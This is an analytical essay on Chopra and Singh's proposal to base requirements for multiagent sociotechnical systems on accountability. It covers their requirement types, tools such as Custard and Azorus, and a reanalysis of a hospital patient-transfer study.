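# Amit K. Chopra and Munindar P. Singh on accountability as the basis of requirements for sociotechnical systems

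## Why Chopra and Singh start from accountability

Amit K. Chopra is a Senior Lecturer in computing at Lancaster University who works on multiagent systems, in which separate programs act for different people and organisations. He studies what these people and organisations expect of one another, and the software that would let them act on those expectations. He and Munindar P. Singh of North Carolina State University argue that anyone who specifies a shared software system should begin by stating who is accountable to whom, and for what.

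The argument belongs to requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that settles what a system has to do. When a program has one owner, engineers can largely settle this by asking the owner. It is harder when hospital departments or trading firms deal with one another through software, since each has its own purposes and none fully controls the rest. Chopra and Singh use the term sociotechnical system for any system in which two or more autonomous parties interact with the support of technology. The parties, called principals, are people or organisations that can answer for their conduct, so software is never a principal. A program that works on a principal's behalf is an agent, and though it may do most of the work, the requirements still fall on the principal.

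The argument exists in three versions. Chopra and Singh presented it in 2014 at a workshop on requirements engineering and law in Karlskrona, Sweden. The workshop accepted a full paper, but they chose to publish only a one-page abstract, *The thing itself speaks*. The full text, a ten-page manuscript with the same title, is on Chopra's website. The revised version, *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems*, came out in 2021 in a theme issue that Singh co-edited for the magazine *IEEE Internet Computing*. It is the version of record, but several of the more detailed arguments against rival approaches are only in the manuscript. Singh was still teaching the same model in 2025 in a university course, *Social Computing and Decentralized AI*.

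A stock exchange illustrates Chopra and Singh's idea. A member firm answers to the exchange for every order that its trading system sends under the firm's codes. It also answers for testing its systems before connecting them, though it may not test them against the live market. It does not answer to the exchange for how its algorithms choose trades. In the manuscript, Chopra and Singh hold that a specification should cover all of the accountability between the parties and nothing else. Leaving some out makes the specification unsound, and adding anything further ties the parties' systems together more tightly than necessary.

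### Standing and autonomy

Chopra and Singh took their definition of accountability from outside computing. In 2014 they cited a paper in political science and two on healthcare ethics, one by Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel and the other by Linda Emanuel alone. They drew from this literature the idea that accountability is a relation between two parties. The account-taker has standing (a legal term for the right to bring a complaint) to call on the account-giver to explain what it did.

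In 2021 Chopra and Singh traced standing to legitimate expectations. For example, a patient expects a hospital to keep her health records private, and if they leak, she can demand an explanation and possibly a remedy. Most of the things people expect from hospitals give them no right to complain. An expectation gives them that right once the organisation within which the parties deal with each other recognises it as legitimate.

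In political science, Grant and Keohane (2005) wrote about states, the World Bank and other powerful bodies in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*. They argued that accountability requires general recognition that the standards are legitimate, that one party has the authority to exercise power, and that the other has the authority to hold it to account. On this view, a state that attacks another unilaterally is not holding it accountable. In healthcare, Linda Emanuel (1996) distinguished the parties, subject matter and processes of accountability in *A professional response to demands for accountability*. *Preserving Community in Health-Care* (Emanuel, 1997) defined accountability as the process by which a party justifies its actions and policies.

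An autonomous principal is free to act as it pleases, including by breaking a requirement. Chopra and Singh argue that accountability "makes autonomy acceptable" to the other parties, because a principal may violate any expectation it is accountable for, but others can then call it to account. They see the alternatives as chaos, in which breaches have no consequences and nobody can rely on anybody, and tyranny, in which the software blocks every breach and principals can't depart from a rule that fits the situation badly. Their example is a physician who misses a routine appointment because a colleague has called her into an urgent consultation. The patient may trust her less at first, but may trust her more than before after hearing the reason.

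This is a stronger claim than the one in the manuscript, where Chopra and Singh said only that accountability does not conflict with autonomy. It also depends on more conditions. In 2021 they acknowledged that the benefits require suitable monitoring and principals willing to hold each other to account, and that a perfect remedy may be impossible. For example, a patient whose records are already public may get an explanation but little else.

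### Goal dependencies in i* and Tropos

Requirements engineers already had ways to model relations between parties. In i* and Tropos, two related methods, an analyst draws the actors in a system and marks what each depends on the others for. In the manuscript, Chopra and Singh argue at length that these dependencies do not capture accountability. Their main example is a meeting scheduler, a stock example in the field. The initiator, who calls the meeting, depends on a participant for the goal that the participant attend. As Chopra and Singh read the formal definition, this means that the initiator has the goal and the participant is able and willing to achieve it.

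The diagram does not show whether the participant has promised to come. If he never accepted the invitation, he owes the initiator no explanation for staying away, however much she was depending on him. The same dependency would also fit an office in which the initiator is accountable to an important guest for the participant's attendance. Who is accountable to whom can therefore change completely while the dependency stays the same.

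They also object that the definition includes the actors' goals and willingness, which have no bearing on accountability. Someone who accepts an invitation while intending not to attend is as accountable as someone who is eager to attend. A looser reading, in which one actor simply depends on another to make something true, avoids this problem but still doesn't require the other actor to have promised anything. The initiator might depend on an IT operator to repair the scheduling software, but her dependence is unreasonable unless the operator has committed to repairing it. By 2021 Chopra and Singh had reduced the argument to a short paragraph, in which they state that an accountability requirement is what justifies a dependence.

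The i* model also treats the scheduling program as an actor, one that the initiator depends on. Chopra and Singh say it makes little sense to hold the program accountable if no meeting results. The person or organisation that operates the program can answer for it.

Chopra knows these methods well. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists several papers with John Mylopoulos and Paolo Giorgini, who both helped develop Tropos, and some of these papers combine goals with commitments in a single approach. This suggests reading the argument modestly, as showing that a dependency does not entail accountability but leaving open whether one model could usefully include both. In the manuscript, Chopra and Singh call the goal dependency a useful abstraction. They are less satisfied with an attempt by Siena and colleagues to add legal concepts to i*, because it kept the old dependencies and so, in their view, left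 it unclear who was accountable.

### Traceability

In computing, "accountability" often means traceability, the ability to tell who performed an action. Chopra and Singh find this usage in a 2010 paper by Haeberlen on cloud computing. They accept that tracing is an important mechanism for holding someone accountable, but consider it neither necessary nor sufficient.

In one of the manuscript's examples, a nurse leaks a patient's records, and the patient may hold the hospital accountable without finding out which nurse did it. In another, a customer may hold a network provider accountable for a lost connection even if an outside attacker or faulty equipment caused it. And if Alice gets Bob to act for her, so that the violation can be traced only to him, she is still accountable for the requirement she violated. Chopra and Singh add that using Bob may protect her or may expose her to a heavier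 sanction for acting in bad faith. The manuscript's title is a translation of *res ipsa loquitur*, the legal rule under which a court may infer negligence from the accident itself, and the hospital example is much like a case under that rule.

The hospital and the network provider are good examples of this. Alice is a harder case, because Chopra and Singh say elsewhere in the manuscript that accountability is meaningless if the account-taker cannot observe the thing at issue. A patient can observe that her records are out without knowing who let them out. But if Alice's obligation is to refrain from some act herself, nobody can observe her breach without tracing the act back to her. She may remain accountable in principle, but anyone who wants to call her to account will need that trace.

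Chopra and Singh disagree in a similar way with Breaux, Antón and Spafford. As Chopra and Singh report it, those three call a requirement accountable if some mechanism exists to verify it. A requirement that passwords have at least eight characters would then be accountable if a program checked their length. Chopra and Singh want to know which principal answers for the passwords. There must be one, though it could be the IT operator or, less realistically, the user.

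### Deterrence

Joan Feigenbaum and her co-authors came to accountability from computer security, where designers had mostly tried to make forbidden acts impossible. They wanted to add consequences after the fact. Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright (2011), in *Towards a Formal Model of Accountability*, call an entity accountable for obeying a policy if, whenever it violates the policy, it suffers punishment, or could suffer it, with some non-zero probability. Punishment means that the violator ends up worse off than without the violation. In the simplest version the test is an inequality between expected utilities, a utility being a number for how much a party benefits from a course of events:

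E[u | violation] < E[u | no violation]

Both sides start from the moment before the party acts. When an authority punishes, the violation must also cause the punishing event, and the comparison is with a history without the violation or its consequences. A shoplifter who wins the lottery and then pays a small fine has therefore still been punished, although he is richer than when he started.

Chopra and Singh reply with the case of a nurse who is forbidden to give a patient a certain controlled drug without a physician's prescription, and who risks losing a bonus if he does. They object first that attaching a penalty turns the nurse's requirement into "obey, or else pay", so once he has paid he no longer owes anyone an explanation. Second, if the patient's heart is stopping, the nurse may know that he will not be punished, but he is still accountable for giving the drug. Third, sanctions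 come after accountability and are not part of its definition, and the hospital might even reward the nurse for saving a life.

The first objection, that a known penalty removes accountability, is hard to reconcile with what Chopra and Singh allow. In 2021 they allow a sanction as a second, separate requirement. For example, a Charge Nurse, the nurse in charge of a department's shift, has to mark a clean bed as available, and a further requirement may commit the hospital to demoting a Charge Nurse who does not. The manuscript already contained a similar case, in which a physician loses her board certification for prescribing addictive painkillers to children. If a known penalty were enough to remove accountability, these sanctions would cancel the requirements they support.

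The hospital's requirement to demote the Charge Nurse does not cancel the nurse's requirement concerning the bed, because a different party is accountable for each. A demoted nurse may therefore still owe an explanation about the bed. The objection applies only to a penalty that replaces the duty, as a fee does, and not to one imposed in addition to it. Perhaps Chopra and Singh noticed this, since the "obey, or else pay" argument is missing from the 2021 article. Their own version still has a difficulty, because they do not say to whom the hospital owes the demotion, or whether a good explanation from the nurse would release the hospital from it. If the hospital's commitment is unconditional, it would have to demote even a nurse who had an excellent reason, or else break the commitment and account for that.

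The criticism is only partly fair to Feigenbaum and her colleagues. In their model, a violation remains a violation whatever happens later, so a violator who is punished has still not complied. They also don't require that anyone carry out the punishment. They give the example of police who ignore minor crimes to avoid compromising a larger investigation. The minor offenders are still accountable because the police could punish them. A nurse whose hospital could have disciplined him, but thanked him instead, would seem to be accountable for the same reason.

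The complaint that this definition doesn't require a violator to explain anything still holds. One of their own examples shows this better than the nurse does. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a bidder who departs from her true valuation does worse on average. If the policy is to bid truthfully, she is therefore punished automatically and counts as accountable, although it is hard to identify an account-taker, since nobody asks for her reasons or even knows that she broke the rule.

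Chopra and Singh write that these researchers "conflate" accountability with punishment, but they don't mention how openly the researchers discuss the problem. Feigenbaum and colleagues concede that the word "accountability" connotes "answerability", and add that their definitions would still be meaningful if "deterrability" replaced it. The paper that Chopra and Singh cite in 2021 is Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues' *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life*, also from 2011, which lists among its three contributions the question of whether "deterrence" would be the better term. It also includes an emergency case, in which a physician may open the records of another practice's patient if she gives her medical ID and a brief description of the emergency, which auditors can check afterwards. Like the nurse, she has to explain herself, but the rule already provides for her exception,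 whereas he breaks the rule and gives his reasons later.

The claim that sanctions lie outside the definition of accountability also has weaker support than the 2021 article suggests. The article cites only Grant and Keohane for it, but they include the right to impose sanctions in their definition and describe sanctions as a necessary condition of accountability. On this point they are closer to Feigenbaum than to Chopra and Singh. The healthcare literature would have supported the claim better, since Emanuel defines accountability as justification and mentions no penalty, but Chopra and Singh had dropped their healthcare ethics references by 2021. They can still draw the distinction on their own authority, and others draw it too. *Different Forms of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, by Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues in the same theme issue, lists "accountable" and "sanctionable"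 as separate things that an agent may be. The separation is useful to a requirements engineer because the parties can agree on what each must answer for before they agree on any penalties.

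## What an accountability requirement contains

Chopra and Singh's 2021 model starts from what they call an Org, the setting in which the parties deal with one another. A hospital is an Org, and so is a group that meets every week. Members join by taking on a role, such as nurse or buyer, and accept the accountability requirements that come with it. The Org's main function is to organise these requirements and make them legitimate. It may also hear complaints and impose sanctions. An Org that exists only in software has no means of coercion, so it can usually only cancel a membership or pass the complaint to a larger Org.

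An Org is itself a principal, so it can join a larger Org and owe things to its own members, as a hospital does under its contracts with physicians and nurses. A nurse with a complaint against the hospital would therefore have to take it to the hospital, unless a wider Org, such as a court, would hear it. Chopra and Singh don't discuss this problem.

### From expectation to requirement

Suppose a group has a convention that the last person out of the room switches off the lights. The others expect this, but someone who forgets owes nobody an explanation. If the group declares the convention to be a rule, whoever leaves last becomes accountable for the lights. Chopra and Singh don't say to whom, though it is presumably the group. In the 2014 manuscript, they also set aside the possibility that a convention could become a requirement through long practice alone, though they call it important.

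Every requirement has an antecedent, the condition that brings it into force, and a consequent, what it then concerns. If the last person to leave must switch off the lights, the antecedent is being the last to leave and the consequent is switching off the lights. Similarly, a buyer has to pay once she has accepted the price and received the goods, but she owes nothing before then, regardless of what she intends.

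### Five types of requirement

A practical commitment is a promise to bring something about. A seller who offers goods at a price commits to supplying them if the buyer pays. If the buyer pays and the goods never come, the seller has violated the commitment and must answer to the buyer.

A dialectical commitment is a claim that something is true. For example, a seller may state that she owns what she is selling. If she doesn't own it, she is accountable for the false claim even if she delivers on time. In some hospitals, a nurse who calls a Code Blue likewise vouches that a patient has gone into cardiac arrest.

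In a prohibition, the consequent is something the account-giver must not do. For example, an employee who must not reveal confidential information to outsiders is accountable to the employer, and violates the prohibition by revealing it.

An authorization allows someone to do something. For example, a patient may authorize a radiologist to forward her diagnosis to her primary care physician. Chopra and Singh make the patient accountable, rather than the radiologist who will act, because they treat an authorization as a privilege of the person who receives it. The radiologist is entitled to expect that he can send the diagnosis, and to complain to the patient if he can't. The authorization doesn't oblige him to send it. To stop him from sending it to anyone else, the patient needs a separate prohibition.

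A power is similar but concerns changes in what the parties owe one another. A purchaser with the power to cancel an order can end a commitment between herself and the manufacturer by giving notice. In Chopra and Singh's medical example, a radiologist named Alice empowers Bob, a fellow in her department, to issue diagnoses. They write that Alice, the account-giver, must ensure that the consequent is true if the antecedent is, or else the power has failed. Taken literally, this would mean that the power fails whenever Bob chooses not to issue a diagnosis. They presumably mean that if he does issue one, it must count as a diagnosis.

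Chopra and Singh add that a party may have a power without always being allowed to use it. In their example, Alice empowers Bob to diagnose patients who come for routine exams, but not patients with a suspected tumour. This only shows a power with a narrow antecedent. A better example would be a fellow whose diagnoses count for every patient, but whom Alice has forbidden to diagnose tumours. If he diagnosed one anyway, the diagnosis would still count, but he would have to account for it. An engineer would need both a power and a prohibition to model this.

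Chopra and Singh also hold that technology can enforce an authorization, whereas only sanctions can enforce a prohibition. A program that controls access to medical records can let in everyone who has authorization, but no program can stop an employee from repeating a secret over dinner. The claim about prohibitions is too strong as a general rule, since a calendar program could easily enforce a ban on 8 a.m. meetings by refusing to book them. Chopra and Singh had been more careful in *Custard* (2016), where they use prohibitions for acts that are hard to block or that the parties would rather not block.

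The part of the claim about authorizations needs qualifying too, because Chopra and Singh also describe an authorization as a prohibition on the person who grants it. If only sanctions can enforce prohibitions, technology can't fully enforce authorizations either. The access program will let the radiologist in, but whoever controls it can change its settings, and only accountability discourages them from doing so.

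### The meeting scheduler

In the manuscript, Chopra and Singh list five requirements for an office that schedules meetings and classify each by type. They state the requirements in words. The table below uses a notation that is not theirs, which gives the account-giver, account-taker, antecedent and consequent, in that order. It is modelled on *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering* (2012), where C(x, y, r, u) means that x commits to y to bring about u if r becomes true.

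| Label | Type | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Dialectical commitment | commitment(initiator, organisation, calls meeting, purpose is useful and invitees are the right people) |
| A2 | Prohibition | prohibition(initiator, organisation, always, schedules meeting before 10 a.m. or after 3 p.m.) |
| A3 | Practical commitment | commitment(invitee, initiator, accepted, attends) |
| A4 | Practical commitment | commitment(initiator, organisation, meeting is over, lights and appliances are off) |
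| A5 | Practical commitment | commitment(invitee, organisation, meeting is over, own material is gone from the room) |

For A1, Chopra and Singh say only that the initiator is accountable for the meeting's purpose and for the list of invitees. A list can't be true or false, so the claim has to be something like "these are the right people". A4 makes the initiator accountable for the lights even if someone else was the last to leave, whereas the convention makes the last person out accountable.

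Under A3, the requirement takes effect once an invitee accepts, and he fulfils it by attending. If he stays away, he has violated it, and the initiator has standing to ask him why. If she accepts his explanation, for example that his child was ill, he has still violated the requirement, but she may take no further action. If she finds the explanation inadequate, she may trust him less or complain to the organisation, which may impose a sanction.

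Chopra and Singh also word A3 so that the invitee need not attend if the initiator has notified him otherwise, but they leave this exception out of their table. In their model, the exception gives the initiator a power, because she can end the invitee's commitment just by notifying him. A full specification would therefore need at least one more entry.

### What both parties can observe

Chopra and Singh require that both parties be able to observe whatever a requirement mentions. Otherwise the account-taker can't tell whether she has grounds for complaint, and the account-giver may not know that he owes anything. They can observe it later, through records. In the stock exchange example, the member firm has to produce the details of its tests when the exchange demands them.

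Most of the meeting requirements pass this test. The initiator can see whether an invitee has come, and the organisation can see whether the lights are on. A1 is more doubtful, since two people may attend the same meeting and disagree about whether it was useful. The organisation could replace it with a requirement that is easier to check, such as that every invitation state a purpose and an agenda.

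Chopra and Singh hold that accountability doesn't require traceability, which is compatible with this condition only if they mean that some requirements can do without tracing. A4 needs no tracing, because the initiator is accountable for the lights no matter who left them on. Under A5, if the organisation finds a folder on the table, it can't call anyone to account until it learns whose folder it is. Most prohibitions also need tracing, because they forbid a particular party to act. An engineer can sometimes avoid the need for tracing by making one principal accountable for an outcome regardless of who caused it.

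### Computing the state of a requirement

Software that acts for a principal must track what the principal owes and is owed. Christie, Chopra and Singh (2019) point out that norms have an effect only if agents know about them and act on them. For instance, a healthcare provider's agent must know that the provider ought to delete a patient's data on request, and must notice when a patient makes such a request.

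Custard, the language that Chopra and Singh introduced in 2016, determines the state of norms from stored information. An engineer supplies a list of norms and a description of the events that a database records. Custard's compiler turns these into queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. Each query finds the norms that have reached a given stage: created, in force, fulfilled, expired or violated.

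Chopra and Singh's main example is a patient who keeps her health records with an online provider and allows a third party, such as a health coach, to see them. The provider prohibits the coach from forwarding the records. If the database shows that the coach forwarded them, the query for violated prohibitions returns the case. Norms can also refer to other norms. For example, the provider commits to the patient to declare a third party "out of compliance" if it violates the prohibition more than twice in a year.

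If a party has until day 100 to do something, a query on day 50 must not report a violation just because the party has not done it yet. Chopra and Singh prove that Custard avoids this mistake, so a reported violation remains a violation at all later times. They also prove that every query on a finite database gives a finite answer. If an engineer wrote A3 in Custard with the end of the meeting as the deadline, the invitee's absence would become a violation only when the meeting ended, and it would remain one even if the initiator forgave it.

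To show that Custard is useful, Chopra and Singh point to the length of the SQL it generates. Even a simple norm produces queries about ten times as long as the Custard text, some with several layers of nesting, and they argue that writing these by hand would be tedious and error-prone. They report no timings and no trials with programmers.

Custard also differs from the 2021 model in that it does not recognize violations of authorizations. Chopra and Singh assume in Custard that access controls always let authorized parties in, so by definition nobody can violate an authorization, and the compiler produces no query for such violations. They treat powers the same way. Yet their 2021 article, in which the holder of a blocked authorization has standing to complain, recommends starting from a norm language and cites Custard. A radiologist who could not send a diagnosis would have a legitimate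 complaint that Custard could not detect. They say that Custard could accommodate other definitions of violation, so this seems fixable.

### From commitments to messages

Separate organisations often have no shared database, so they learn what has happened from one another's messages. *Clouseau* (Singh and Chopra, 2020) uses the parties' commitments to generate a protocol that sets out which messages each party may send and what information it needs before sending them. Besides the commitments, an engineer specifies the roles, the possible events, which role can bring about each event, and what counts as completion. *Tosca* (2017) had dealt with putting commitments into operation over protocols of this kind.

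Singh and Chopra apply Clouseau to NetBill, a protocol for selling digital goods. In the original NetBill, the buyer asks for a quote, the seller sends one, and the buyer accepts or rejects it. If the buyer accepts, the seller delivers the encrypted goods, the buyer pays, and the seller sends the key. Singh and Chopra replace this fixed order with three commitments, so the seller may also send an unrequested quote and the buyer may pay before delivery. They show that the generated protocols allow exactly the interactions that the specification allows, keep the parties' information consistent, and let the parties finish. At least two roles observe each event, so in a two-party sale, both parties can see everything that their commitments mention.

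In *Azorus*, Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues (2025) address the programming of a single agent. Azorus takes a set of commitments and a protocol and generates an adapter, a layer of code between the agent's reasoning and the network. It works with Jason, a language in which programmers describe an agent by its beliefs, goals and plans. The adapter tracks which messages the agent may send and the state of each commitment, and the programmer decides what the agent does with this information.

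In their example, a seller offers goods and commits to shipping them within five seconds if payment arrives within five seconds of the offer. If the seller misses the shipping deadline, a further commitment requires a refund within two seconds. The seller's agent can ship as soon as the payment arrives, or give a refund if the goods are out of stock. It can also look for commitments that it will violate within the next ten seconds unless it ships, so it can choose to let a violation happen.

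Chopra and colleagues evaluate Azorus conceptually. Their example protocol has only six kinds of message, but these can be sent and received in 658 different complete sequences, which a programmer without Azorus would have to handle by hand. They give two examples of mistakes that could result. Without support for commitments, an agent might ship goods after a payment that came too late. Without support for protocols, it might send both the goods and a refund. These examples make the benefit plausible, but they don't measure how often programmers make such mistakes or how much time Azorus saves.

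The example also doesn't meet the observability condition. The bank reports the payment to the seller but not to the buyer, so the buyer can't see the event that brings the seller's commitment to ship into force, even though she is the account-taker. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring commitments may require more, such as shared records or techniques that keep the agents' views aligned.

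Azorus extends an earlier tool, Orpheus (Baldoni, Christie and colleagues, 2025), which lets programmers organise an agent around its goals instead of its reactions to messages. Another tool, Kiko (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2023), stops agents from breaking the protocol. For example, if a buyer's agent tries to accept and reject the same quote, Kiko sends neither message. This is compatible with autonomy as Chopra and Singh understand it, since Kiko blocks contradictory messages but does not force anyone to keep a promise. The most recent tool, Peach (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2026), is designed to work whether agents communicate by messages or through shared memory.

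Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025), in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, list six tools that are still active, at different stages of development. They rate three as stable: Kiko; Mandrake, which handles lost or delayed messages; and Tango, which checks protocols for errors. For a purchase with three messages, Tango took about a thousandth of a second to check that the parties could always finish, and about as long to check that their information could not conflict. Orpheus is in beta, as is Cupid, the language in which Azorus users write commitments. Azorus is in alpha. Custard and Clouseau are not on the list. Of the six, only Cupid and Azorus represent accountability requirements, and both handle only commitments, so an engineer who wanted to use prohibitions, authorizations or powers would have to go back to Custard.

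### Why workflows lose accountability

Chopra and Singh complain that existing tools for business processes "compile out" accountability by turning the relations between the parties into a procedure, such as a workflow (a fixed series of steps). A workflow for meetings might consist of sending an invitation, recording the reply and holding the meeting. The designer may have known that an invitee who accepts is accountable to the initiator, but that relation is no longer in the software. If the invitee has two appointments at the same time, his agent can't tell from the workflow whom he would have to answer to for missing each one.

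In the manuscript, Chopra and Singh make the same complaint about access control. A hospital may give physicians access to records because of what physicians owe their patients, but the software only checks whether the user has the role of physician. A program may also refuse every request once a resource reaches capacity, whereas Chopra and Singh would have a principal decide what to do with the request and be accountable for the decision. In 2025, Chopra and colleagues extended the criticism of workflows to current frameworks for AI agents, many of which run agents through a graph of tasks. They consider this too rigid for agents that could otherwise respond to unexpected events.

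A similar complaint applies to Clouseau. Singh and Chopra describe it as "compiling meanings into flexible protocols", and the protocol it produces contains messages and the information they carry, but no commitments. The protocol leaves the parties much more freedom than a workflow does. However, an agent with only the protocol could determine which messages it could send, but not which commitments it would break by staying silent. It would also need the original commitments, and Azorus keeps both the protocol and the commitments available while the agent is running.

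## The hospital patient-transfer case

Chopra and Singh test their model most fully on a hospital, by reanalysing a 2010 study by Abraham and Reddy of how patients move between departments. Abraham and Reddy observed transfers and interviewed staff at an academic hospital with 501 beds and 50,000 emergency visits a year. Emergency sent the patients, Neurosciences received them, and Inpatient Access, a non-clinical department, assigned the beds.

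In the intended workflow, a physician enters a transfer order in the electronic medical record. Inpatient Access chooses a bed using a separate bed-tracking system and pages the Charge Nurse in Neurosciences. If she confirms the bed, Inpatient Access pages the Charge Nurse in Emergency, who gives the Neurosciences nurse a report on the patient and then arranges the move.

In practice, the Neurosciences nurse was often not ready to take the report. Patients then stayed in Emergency for hours longer than necessary, and the Emergency nurse sometimes forgot important details in the meantime. Emergency also moved some patients without telling Inpatient Access, and some arrived in Neurosciences unexpectedly. After disputes over beds, Charge Nurses withheld information, refused transfers and delayed discharges to avoid new admissions.

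Abraham and Reddy recommended software that would help the departments balance their goals and set priorities together, and would support the staff who mediate between them. Chopra and Singh took ten problems from the study and proposed accountability requirements for each, because they believe many such problems arise when it is unclear who is accountable to whom.

### Four of the ten problems

Inpatient Access had complete authority over beds, although clinical staff cared for the patients. The staff felt powerless, their dealings with Inpatient Access suffered, and inappropriate transfers followed. In the 2021 solution, Inpatient Access commits to the sending and receiving departments that its assignments will respect their reasonable constraints, such as the time needed to settle a patient in. Inpatient Access still chooses the bed, but a Charge Nurse who gets three new patients at once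 can demand an explanation. The requirement doesn't define what counts as reasonable, or specify whose constraints come first when Emergency is full and Neurosciences is short of nurses.

The inpatient departments also complained that patients from Emergency were not well kept and often had incomplete lab work. Emergency's Charge Nurse did not think that Emergency was responsible for keeping patients well. Chopra and Singh have Emergency commit to the patient that the lab work will be complete. Since staff may have too much to do, the hospital also gives employees the power to decline assignments beyond their capacity, perhaps on terms negotiated with a union. A nurse who declines a task no longer has to do it, but Emergency is still committed to the patient and must find someone else to do the lab work or explain why nobody did.

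The patient would have trouble enforcing this commitment because she may not know which tests she was supposed to have. The nurses in Neurosciences would notice a missing result, but the commitment gives them no standing to complain. This arrangement seems to conflict with Chopra and Singh's observability condition. A second commitment, from Emergency to Neurosciences, would solve the problem.

Clinical departments were supposed to report free beds to Inpatient Access, but nurses near the end of a shift sometimes didn't, because reporting a bed could mean an hour of cumbersome work. Chopra and Singh have Neurosciences commit to the hospital to update its bed information as soon as a bed comes free. They say this commitment doesn't guarantee the update, but gives the hospital grounds for holding Neurosciences accountable. The hospital would still need another way to find out about an unreported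 bed, such as comparing discharge records with the bed-tracking system. The nurses would also have the same reason to delay, and one might even use the new power to decline the work as beyond her capacity.

The medical record software did not notify Charge Nurses when a physician entered a transfer order. Nurses had to keep checking for orders, and sometimes learned of one only when Inpatient Access told them that a bed was ready. The obvious remedy is a notification feature. Chopra and Singh arrive at the same feature by having the IT operator, who runs the software, commit to the hospital to notify departments of transfer orders. The operator must then configure the software accordingly. Unlike a plain list of features, this commitment establishes whom the hospital can ask for an explanation if a notification fails to arrive. A nurse who misses an order has to go through the hospital, since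 the operator has made no commitment to her.

### The patient as a principal

Chopra and Singh observe that Abraham and Reddy treat the patient as an "object" of interaction among the staff. In Chopra and Singh's model, the patient is a principal like the other parties. The hospital commits to her that it will provide adequate care, and each department commits to the hospital that it will provide its part. A patient who spends hours waiting for a transfer may therefore have a complaint against the hospital even if every nurse followed the workflow.

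Chopra and Singh also use these commitments to address a conflict of priorities. Emergency wants to move patients quickly to make room for new ones, while the inpatient departments put longer-term care ahead of speed. Chopra and Singh argue that the duty of care counterbalances the pressure for speed. But the hospital presumably owes adequate care to the people waiting to get into Emergency as well, so the duty of care can also be a reason to hurry. The hospital would still have to decide how to balance the two groups of patients. Some patients will be too ill to demand an explanation, and Chopra and Singh don't say who could do so for them.

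Chopra and Singh criticise the workflow because it doesn't show who would be accountable if a physician ordered a transfer and nobody moved the patient. Their own requirements don't directly specify this either. They cover the bed, the lab work, the report and the notifications, but nobody commits to moving the patient in either version. The general duty of care may cover the move, but the hospital would still have to work out which department had failed.

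### What the case can support

Chopra and Singh concede that modelling accountability does not guarantee that the hospital will avoid the ten problems, since nobody can force autonomous principals to fulfil their requirements. They claim it makes the parties more aware of what they expect of one another and gives the hospital a basis for analysing what went wrong. They report no deployment, comparison group or measured outcome, such as how long patients waited, in either the manuscript or the 2021 article. The requirements are best read as proposals, because by Chopra and Singh's definition they would become accountability requirements only once the hospital recognised them as legitimate.

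Their diagnosis also fits some of the problems better than others. It fits the lab work well, because Emergency's Charge Nurse and the inpatient departments disagreed about whose job it was to keep patients well, and an explicit requirement would settle that. It fits the unreported beds less well, because the nurses who put off reporting a bed seem to have been avoiding work, and there is no sign that they were unsure whether to report it. Less cumbersome software might help more than a clearer duty.

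Abraham and Reddy returned to patient transfers in *Re-coordinating activities* (2013), a field study of how work within departments and work between them can disrupt each other, and how staff limit the effects. Clearer accountability could establish who has to deal with the problems when a shift change interferes with a transfer, but it would not prevent the interference.

Chopra and Singh knew the problems before they wrote the requirements, so it is not surprising that each problem has a matching requirement. A harder test would be to give analysts only the intended workflow, ask them where accountability was missing, and see whether they predicted the failures that Abraham and Reddy observed.

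### Two sets of answers

The 2014 manuscript covers the same ten problems, but many of its solutions differ. The table compares the two versions for the four problems above.

| Problem | 2014 manuscript | 2021 article |
|---|---|---|
| Imposed bed assignments | Inpatient Access makes a dialectical commitment to the clinical departments for its decisions | Inpatient Access makes a practical commitment to the sending and receiving departments to respect their constraints |
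| Incomplete lab work | Emergency commits to the receiving departments to provide a complete report; the hospital commits to all departments to monitor workloads | Emergency commits to the patient to complete the lab work; the hospital gives employees the power to decline excess work |
| Unreported beds | Nurses commit to the hospital to update the information | Neurosciences commits to the hospital to update the information |
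| No notice of transfer orders | The IT operator commits to notifying nurses, with no account-taker named | The IT operator commits to the hospital to notify departments |

Some of the changes are improvements. A bed assignment is a decision, not a claim, so the 2014 dialectical commitment left it unclear what Inpatient Access was vouching for. The commitment to a complete report also did not fully address the lab work problem, since Emergency could send a complete report showing half the tests still outstanding.

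Other changes replace one reasonable arrangement with another. If Neurosciences is accountable for reporting beds, instead of individual nurses, the hospital doesn't have to trace a missed report to a particular nurse, but no nurse is accountable for reporting until the department assigns the task. If the hospital promises to monitor workloads, its departments have grounds for complaint when staff have too much to do. Letting nurses decline work instead relieves an overloaded nurse immediately, but may leave a colleague with the task.

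Chopra and Singh don't explain why they made these changes. They applied almost the same model to the same ten problems both times, but reached different conclusions about who should be accountable, to whom or for what. An engineer can learn from the model what a requirement has to specify, but not which requirements a hospital should have. Two engineers could both follow it correctly and give the nurses quite different duties. Other modelling methods also leave room for judgement, but it matters who makes the judgement here because it concerns people's obligations at work.

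### Protos

In 2014, Chopra and Singh left methods for deriving accountability requirements to future work. In 2021, they pointed to two existing approaches, Protos and Canary, but did not report applying either to the hospital case.

Chopra, Dalpiaz and colleagues (2014), in *Protos*, start from what each stakeholder needs and work towards a set of commitments between them. The finished design should satisfy this condition:

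A, E, S ⊢ R

Here R is the set of stakeholders' requirements, S is the set of commitments, A is the set of assumptions about the setting, and E is the assumption that everyone keeps their commitments. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from S, A and E.

At the start, every requirement is an unmet need. Stakeholders can break a need into more specific ones, obtain a commitment from someone else, or take responsibility for meeting the need themselves. If a commitment is conditional, its condition usually becomes a new need. The design is complete when no unmet needs remain.

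In an insurance example, a car owner needs to be prepared for an accident and an insurer needs to sell policies. The insurer commits to covering the owner if she buys a policy, and she commits to buying one if covered. They then specify that buying a policy means supplying personal data and paying a fee, and that cover means repairing the car. A mechanic, who needs to earn money, commits to the insurer to fix the car if paid, and the insurer commits to paying if the mechanic fixes it. Each party takes responsibility for whatever remains.

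Chopra and colleagues prove that a design reached through such steps satisfies the original requirements, given the assumptions. They also show that the same need can lead to more than one valid design. For example, if Neurosciences needs complete lab work, it could obtain a commitment from Emergency or do the missing tests itself. Either design would be valid in Protos, so Protos could be used to check that a set of commitments meets everyone's needs without settling whether the 2014 or the 2021 solution is better.

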